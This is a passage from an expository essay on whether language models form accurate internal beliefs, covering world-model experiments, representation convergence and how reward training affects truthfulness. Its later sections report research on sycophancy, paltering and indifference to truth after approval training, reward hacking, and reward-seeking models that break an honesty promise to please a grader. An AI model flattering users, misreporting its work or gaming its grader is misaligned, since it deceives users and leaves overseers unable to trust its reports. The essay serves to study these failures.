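| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Recognises continuations that separate two places | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips when 10% of turns are detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

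All the networks made the same kind of prediction about the same city, so this experiment varied the data and not the tasks or the environment. Random walks include streets that a sensible driver would avoid, which gives the network information it needs after a detour. But even the network trained on random walks did not have a correct map. A map reconstructed from its routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

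The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The training sets contained 91 million random walks, 31 million routes with altered streets and only 2.9 million shortest routes, and the network trained on shortest routes was much smaller than the other two. The amount of data and the size of the network probably don't explain most of the difference in results, though. The network trained on altered streets had over ten times as much data as the one trained on shortest routes, and about 17 times as many parameters, but did no better overall.

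Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games treated identical positions alike in 98% of test cases, while one trained on championship games almost never did. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, the first network produced valid games 97% of the time and the second 5%.

### The same comparison in chess

Later work on chess gives a more complicated picture. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on either random games or games played by people and chess engines. They then tested each network against opponents designed to draw it into an illegal move. The strongest opponent chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable.

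None of the networks had fully learned the rules, although those trained on the most data chose legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. With half a million games of either kind, random games had no clear advantage over high-quality ones. Even an opponent that moved at random eventually led the network trained on random games to make an illegal move in 95% of games, compared with 82% for the network trained on high-quality games. With larger training sets, the strongest opponent got an illegal move 97% of the time from a network trained on 10 million random games, but less than 40% of the time from one trained on 16 million human games.

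But the human games had not taught that network the rules of chess. When the researchers began each game with 60 random legal moves, the strongest opponent's success rate against the network rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think the network had seemed reliable because it steered games toward familiar positions.

Their test may also put networks trained on random games at a disadvantage. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a network correctly gives each a probability of about 3%. An illegal move with a probability of 4% would then be its top choice. A network trained on human games might give one good move 50%, so small errors about other moves would not change its top choice. Vafa and colleagues instead counted every continuation with a probability above 1%, which penalises a network for giving very low probabilities to legal moves that good players avoid. The results are therefore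 compatible. Random games and routes teach a network more about what is possible, while purposeful ones can make it more reliable in situations like those in its training data.

### Recovering a hidden fact from several tasks

Giving a network several tasks that depend on the same hidden fact might make it represent that fact. Suppose a network receives noisy readings of a ship's position and has to state the probability that the ship is east of a lighthouse. If the errors in its position estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 km, the correct probability is

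P = Φ(d / 1 km)

where d is the estimated distance east of the lighthouse and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. An answer of 84% therefore implies that the ship is about 1 km to the east. If the network also gives a 69% probability that the ship is north of a pier, its estimate must be about half a kilometre to the north. From two yes-or-no questions, an observer can recover the whole position.

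Questions about other landmarks depend on the same two coordinates, so a network that must answer many of them could save a lot of space by storing the coordinates once. This works because the network has to give accurate probabilities. If training checked only which side of a line the ship was on, a few questions would narrow the ship's position to a region rather than a point.

But a network with spare capacity can also learn its tasks separately. Balogh and Jelasity gave half of their chess networks the extra task of reporting which piece stood on each square, hoping this would help them choose legal moves. The extra task made almost no difference. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent's success rate went from 97.2% to 97.6%. The adjustments that would have improved a network's report of the board were nearly unrelated to those that would have improved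 its moves.

When one network trained on human games made an illegal move, its own report of the board was often accurate enough to show that the move was illegal. In tests with an opponent that tried to confuse the board report, only about 2% of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board it reported. The information about the board had little influence on the moves, so it hardly counts as a belief in the functional sense. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same fact without the network using one representation of it for both.

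### The diversity hypothesis

Some evidence about varied environments comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and traps to collect a coin. A program generates its levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many different levels as they like. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents need to train on far more levels than earlier studies had used in order to do well on new ones. An agent trained on only a few levels can succeed on them by memorising what to do at each point.

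*Understanding RL Vision* examines a network trained on CoinRun. The researchers found parts of the network that responded to particular hazards, edited them, and checked which hazards the edited agents then failed to avoid. This is good evidence that the agent used those parts to recognise hazards. They also proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which predicts that agents trained in more diverse environments are easier to interpret. They supported it by comparing how interpretable networks were with how well they generalised.

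This fits the idea that varied levels reward detecting enemies themselves, rather than the scenery that happens to surround them in a few levels. But interpretability is an indirect measure of accuracy, because it depends on whether a person can recognise what part of a network responds to. An accurate internal state might use categories that people don't have. A correlation between interpretability and generalisation also doesn't show that one causes the other, since more varied training could produce both.

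### Are large models becoming alike?

Nobody can check a real language model's whole internal picture against a known set of rules, but researchers can compare models with one another. Different models seem to become more alike as they grow. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that what we perceive is only a shadow of a more fundamental reality.

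One of their arguments is that fewer internal representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks should end up with similar ones. This resembles Dalla Riva's result that a new task can only add to the distinctions a creature needs. But that result does not determine how a system arranges its internal states, so two models could draw exactly the same distinctions and still arrange their states quite differently.

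A common measure of similarity between two models' representations compares neighbours. Researchers give both models the same items, such as pictures and their captions. For each item, they find the k others that each model represents as closest to it. If the three nearest to "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one model and "wolf", "fox" and "horse" in the other, the score for "dog" is 2/3. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the models' whole tables of similarities between items, and a score of 1 means the tables match apart from scale.

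The evidence has always depended on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues themselves saw only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA as the measure.

### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of large models can raise similarity scores even if the models have nothing in common. One is width, the number of values a model uses to represent each item. If two models assigned d purely random values to each of n items, their CKA would be about

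d / (n + d)

With 1,000 values and 1,000 items, this gives 0.5. The neighbour score is much less vulnerable, because chance agreement is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

The other feature is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

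To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items between models and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The growing similarity in the models' overall structure then largely disappeared. Image models and text models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They call this more modest convergence "Aristotelian" because it concerns relations between things.

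In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Fourteen trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with one another, compared with 0.864 for untrained versions of the same models, with random parameters. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design and that training makes them less alike.

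Their CKA scores are not corrected for chance. Two models that each used 3,000 random values for each of the 800 problems would score about 0.79, so 0.864 is less impressive than it looks. But chance can't explain their neighbour scores, which were 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Untrained models probably have high neighbour scores because they process text in similar ways, so problems with similar wording get similar internal states. A high score can therefore reflect similar wording rather than knowledge of the subject.

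Usama and Chang also found that models' internal representations were more alike on problems most models got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do it similarly.

### Evidence that training does produce agreement

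Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, defend the hypothesis with a different measure. They used some of the items to rotate one model's internal space to match another's as closely as possible, then tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", pointed in the same direction in both models. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

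Across 44 trained models, the average similarity was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. Untrained models scored close to zero on the corresponding test with individual items, so shared design does not account for all the similarity. This is consistent with Usama and Chang's result, because models can share crude features of the text before training and agree on the relations between concepts only after it.

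Bangachev and colleagues trace the agreement to the way models represent an object as a combination of attributes. They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, agreed more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as random error does with more samples. More data would therefore make models agree more, whether or not the data were accurate.

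Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether models become alike when they learn to predict the same world. To each of several vision networks, trained by different methods, they added a new network that learned to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments. During training, most of the added networks became more similar to one another internally, but not more similar to the vision networks that supplied their input. The one attached to ResNet, an older type of vision network, did not clearly converge with the others. It was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so the result could fit the view that capable models converge. However, all the models trained on the same environments, so the experiment can't show whether their similarity reflects the world or only their shared data.

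### Why agreement is not truth

Models whose sources share an error will agree on it, as with the copied misprint about the bridge. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and every question has nine equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, they give the same right answer to 64% of questions and the same wrong answer to only 0.4%, so when they agree they are right more than 99% of the time. If instead half of each model's errors come from a shared source that leads both to the same wrong answer on 10% of all questions, and their other errors are independent, they are right only about 88% of the time when they agree.

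Adding more models of the same kind would not solve this. When ten such models all agree, their answer is right only about 73% of the time, because they always agree when they share an error, while independent errors often keep them from all agreeing on the other questions.

Models can also agree on something true but incomplete. For example, two networks might both represent orbits as ellipses without representing the forces that produce them.

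Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the more basic objection that similarity between models does not settle what their internal states represent. If a state is active when a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light, it could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or anything that looks roughly like a dog. Finding the same state in another model would not settle which. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also need to find out how the rest of the model uses the state and how the state contributes to the model's successes and failures.

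To test whether a model's internal picture converges on the world or on its training data, an experiment needs data that disagree with the world. Researchers could simulate a town and generate texts about it from several groups of imaginary writers, each group with its own consistent error. For example, one group might always put the bridge north of the mill when it is south of it. The texts would also include independent evidence, such as travel times, that fits only the true position. Some networks would train on one group's texts and others on the same amount of text from many groups.

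If networks mainly absorb what their sources claim, those trained on the same group should share its error, and networks trained on different groups should disagree about the bridge. If they use the evidence to work out the town's layout, networks trained on different groups should agree on the bridge's true position, and more often as the evidence becomes more varied. The researchers could then alter the internal state that seems to represent the bridge's position and see whether the network's directions change. They could also move the bridge in the simulation, generate new texts that keep the old errors in the writers' claims, and retrain the networks. A network whose belief tracks the bridge should put it in the new place.

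## Do rewards and human approval push beliefs toward the truth or away from it?

A language model that has only been pre-trained may answer a question about the capital of Australia with more quiz questions, because quizzes usually continue that way. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through post-training. They typically first train it to imitate example answers, then train it on rewards that people or programs give to its own answers.

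Pre-training favours whatever predicts the text, errors included. Training on rewards favours whatever the grader likes, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how it does so with an equation from population genetics. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour, such as admitting doubt, and let g be how much higher those answers score than the rest. Answers with the behaviour are then g(1 − π) above the average, and the others are gπ below it. Each answer makes similar answers more or less likely in proportion to that distance, so the log-odds of the behaviour rise at a rate proportional to

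g × π × (1 − π)

A behaviour that appears in half of the answers spreads about 25 times as fast as an equally rewarded one that appears in 1% of them, and one that never occurs can't spread. The developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately when they used both starting frequency and reward advantage than when they used starting frequency alone. Truth affects this process only through the reward advantage, which depends on the grader.

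### Checking the answer and recording approval

In mathematics and programming, a grader can often check the answer itself. A program compares the model's result with a known correct answer, or runs the model's code against tests. If a model believes that a(b + c) = ab + c, it loses reward whenever that mistake produces a wrong result, much as in Yudkowsky's "reality hits back" argument.

Other rewards are based on human approval. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the reply, so her rating reflects how helpful it seemed. If a confident wrong answer seems more helpful than a hesitant right one, training will favour the wrong answer. Developers often use such ratings to train a reward model, which then repeats the raters' mistakes when it scores answers that nobody has rated.

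Automatic checks also leave a lot unexamined. A program that compares only final results penalises a false belief about algebra, but not a false claim to have double-checked the working. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) where a scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. The scorer therefore rewards the agent for finishing even when people would have wanted it to stop. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models can learn to overstate the correctness of their answers, sometimes while their normal scores stay the same or improve.

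### Why guessing pays

Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce its argument that pre-training produces such errors and that later grading preserves them.

The argument about pre-training applies even to text without any errors. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can know it only if the training text mentioned it. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. A model that imitates the text well will still produce dates for people whose birthdays never appeared, because the text usually gives a date. If 20% of birthday facts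 appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts some corrections from this figure, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model with 100 million training examples.

The theorem depends on a particular notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as whatever the documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all the training text is valid, and myths in the text would add further errors.

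A model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way, and the tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance. Under right-or-wrong grading, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

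The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and to take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score from answering at two confidence levels. Saying "I don't know" always scores zero.

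| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if 60% confident | Score if 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Varying the threshold makes the exact probability matter, as varied stakes did in Nayebi's lotteries. Suppose developers pick t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever t is below some level c. Averaging the formula over all thresholds gives

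c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

which is highest when c equals p. If the model's answers are right 80% of the time, it averages 0.48 points by acting 80% confident, 0.35 by acting 95% confident and 0.36 by acting 50% confident. Such variety would improve a model's beliefs about its own knowledge, provided that the answer key is right.

### Calibration before and after reward training

Kalai and colleagues reproduce a 2023 OpenAI chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but its calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Right-or-wrong grading would have this effect even on a model whose beliefs had not changed, so the chart does not by itself show that reinforcement learning damaged the model's beliefs.

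Suppose a model's evidence favours option A over option B by 70% to 30%. Log loss is lowest if it outputs A with a probability of 0.7. Now let it earn a point for each correct answer. If it outputs A with probability a, its expected score is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

which is highest when a = 1. Reward therefore pushes the output probability toward certainty while the evidence still supports only 70%. After such training, the probability of an output describes what the model will do and may no longer describe how likely the answer is to be true.

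The chart therefore can't show whether GPT-4 lost information about its own uncertainty. Finding out would require asking the model for its confidence, or offering it bets, as Smolin and Wilder did. The evidence is also more than three years old, and developers now train models on rewards in other ways and for longer. In principle, training on rewards could improve calibration or worsen it, since a reward that scores stated confidence with a proper scoring rule would improve it.

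### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them to win approval, regardless of the facts. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants, which often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. The researchers also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one, which helps explain why training on approval would encourage sycophancy.

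If an assistant says that the capital of Australia is Canberra but switches to Sydney when a user objects, it may still believe the first answer. It will probably say Canberra again in a new conversation, which would show that it still has the information. It is harder to tell what happens within the original conversation. The model might still represent Canberra as correct and say Sydney to please the user, or the objection might change what it represents, as role-play did in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

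Some change of belief would even be reasonable, because an objection is evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right falls to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 60%

The model should sound less certain but keep its answer. Rewarding agreement teaches it to give way even so.

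### "Machine bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to say the opposite. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on human approval makes language models indifferent to the truth in this sense.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, so she asks an AI assistant. In some cases the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it lacked it, and in the rest they gave no information about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8b with a version trained for immediate user satisfaction, and counted how often each claimed that the product had the feature.

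| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims. Afterwards it supported only 39%, little better than the 33% expected if the assistant had always claimed the feature, since the three cases were equally common.

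To see whether the model's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They conclude that the training did not make the model much more confused about the truth but made it less committed to reporting it. They measure indifference with a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's internal probability that a statement is true and whether the model claims it is true. An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both have an index near zero. An index near 1 means that the model's claims and beliefs are unrelated.

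A correct multiple-choice answer shows that the model still had the information, because a model that had lost it could not have answered correctly in any format. The answer is still an output, though, so it doesn't show the model's beliefs directly. On the functional definition, the belief had become weaker in one respect, since it no longer had much influence on what the assistant told customers.

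The experiment tests only short-lived beliefs, because the product information was in the prompt. It doesn't show whether training on approval erodes stored knowledge. An assistant can praise every product without knowing anything about them, so this reward doesn't reinforce such knowledge, though it doesn't directly remove it either. The timing of the rating also matters, because a customer who rated the assistant after using the product for a week would penalise many of the claims that pleased her in the shop.

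Liang and colleagues found that the training also increased paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Checking only for false statements would miss this. The finding relies on a language model's labels, which matched the majority of human raters 70 to 90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another about what counted as bullshit.

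### Training on truth and getting a political lean

Rewarding true statements directly is one way to try to avoid the problems with approval. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to do this and found an unexpected side effect. They used Pythia models of three sizes and four collections of true and false statements: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts written by other language models. Each model learned to score true statements higher.

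The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was that the collections contained political material. They found such material in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, but the lean appeared even though they had removed it before training. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones share a style, such as using fewer negations. They trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words, and it showed a similar lean on the computer-written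 facts but no clear relationship on the other three collections. Style therefore probably explains some of the lean, but not most.

They did not determine the origin, though they suggest that the models may have learned during pre-training how politicised some issues are. Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas offers one possible explanation. If writers who are accurate about science also tend to express left-leaning views in the pre-training text, training a model to favour what they say about science could also raise the scores it gives their political views. Nobody has tested this explanation in this case.

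Some left-leaning statements may also have scored higher because they relied on better-supported facts, for example about climate change. That would not easily explain why the lean was especially strong on labour unions, or why the models favoured the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Many political statements are also about what a government should do, which facts alone cannot settle. GPT-3.5 wrote all the pairs, so it may have expressed one side's views more persuasively.

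The scores show that rewarding truth on questions with known answers can also change a model's outputs on questions where nobody checked them, and that this change may follow associations in the text instead of evidence. They don't show that either side is right more often.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can gain by anticipating a grader's mistakes, as Yudkowsky noted of human raters. Suppose a grader marks 95 answers in 100 correctly and makes predictable mistakes on the other five. A model that always answers truthfully scores 95, while one that always gives the answer the grader expects scores 100. The second model usually needs accurate beliefs about both the subject and the grader, since the grader is mostly right. Reward can therefore favour true beliefs while also favouring false statements on the questions the grader gets wrong.

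Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking is different, and means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a computer-controlled boat that hacks its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, without any concept of a grader. A model is reward-seeking without hacking if it considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

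A reward-seeking model and an honest one often behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference by changing what models believed about the grader. They planted these beliefs with invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues had done. They taught one copy of a model that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The more the two copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

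The documents had to describe two opposing authorities because, in an early version of the experiment, models that learned about only one authority's preference tended to assume that the others shared it. For instance, if the grader likes a certain coding style, a model might adopt it because it believes users like it too. To check the corrected method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks.

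They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

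The planted belief clearly guided action in this test, and more strongly after more training on rewards. But the researchers had supplied the belief, so the test doesn't show that training produces accurate beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from Anthropic that training can do this. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented environments with easily exploited graders differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers altered the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

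*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

### Does variety encourage reward-seeking?

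If an agent has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, its developers can add levels where the coin is somewhere else. The agent will fail in those levels, and training will correct it. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this remedy works against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader will do whatever earns the reward in the new levels too.

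Variety might even make reward-seeking more common. Suppose each type of task has its own habit that earns full reward, while reward-seeking earns full reward on every type. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training makes the behaviours that succeed in it 1.01 times as common relative to the others. After 1,000 rounds on one type of task, that task's habit and reward-seeking have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as common. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly across ten types, each habit grows in only 100 rounds, while reward-seeking grows in all 1,000. The extra 900 rounds multiply reward-seeking's frequency relative to each habit by about 7,700, so it overtakes them all.

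This calculation is too simple because, unlike the equation in *Beam Model Technical Report*, it lets a rare behaviour grow as fast as a common one. More careful models give similar results. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the more varied the training, the rarer reward-seeking can be at the start and still come to dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

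But other strategies besides reward-seeking also work across environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* agrees that widely useful patterns may have an advantage because training reinforces them more often, though it describes several other motives that would do equally well. Working out the facts carefully and doing the task as intended also succeeds almost everywhere. The argument from variety therefore supports accurate beliefs about the world as well as accurate beliefs about graders. Which strategy does best depends on the cases where the grader is wrong.

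The effect of adding environments depends on whether their graders make the same mistakes. If they all overrate confident answers, a model can learn to sound confident, and each new environment reinforces the habit. If one grader overrates confidence, another overrates caution and a third has a faulty answer key, a model has to identify the grader before it can exploit the mistake. When it can't, the truthful answer may be its best option. Varied graders could therefore help more than varied tasks, though none of these studies tests this directly.

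### From questions with answers to questions without

Looking for counterexamples is as useful in a legal argument as in a proof, so a model that learns this habit on checkable questions should also reason better where nobody can check its answers. But training might also teach narrower habits that have no equivalent in law, such as changing code until it passes the tests.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that training for honesty, at least, can carry over to new situations. OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The models improved on dozens of tests of good conduct, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and the improvement persisted when researchers tried to undo it with hostile prompts. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but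 found much weaker effects on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training scenarios weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

This kind of training could narrow the gap seen in the simulated shop between what a model represents and what it tells users. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's beliefs are accurate, because greater honesty doesn't correct mistaken beliefs and only makes the model report them more faithfully.

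Research by AI systems on AI safety allows a rough comparison of work that can be checked and work that can't. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception, in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic chose these problems partly because benchmarks could measure success. Where flawed human judgement is the only check, people could miss the agents' errors.

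*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests the ability to judge research before anyone has carried it out. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. From the confident judgements, Baig, Joren and Benton selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the higher-scoring proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although they were among the best models at general tasks with measurable results.

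With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Almost all of them scored within two standard deviations of chance. These results count against the idea that skill on checkable tasks automatically brings good judgement about research. But they don't isolate the effect of training. That would require testing the same model before and after it trained on checkable questions.

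The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Before their discussions, the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Graders often reward direct answers, so training on rewards may have taught models to overvalue directness, but the test can't show where the tendency came from.
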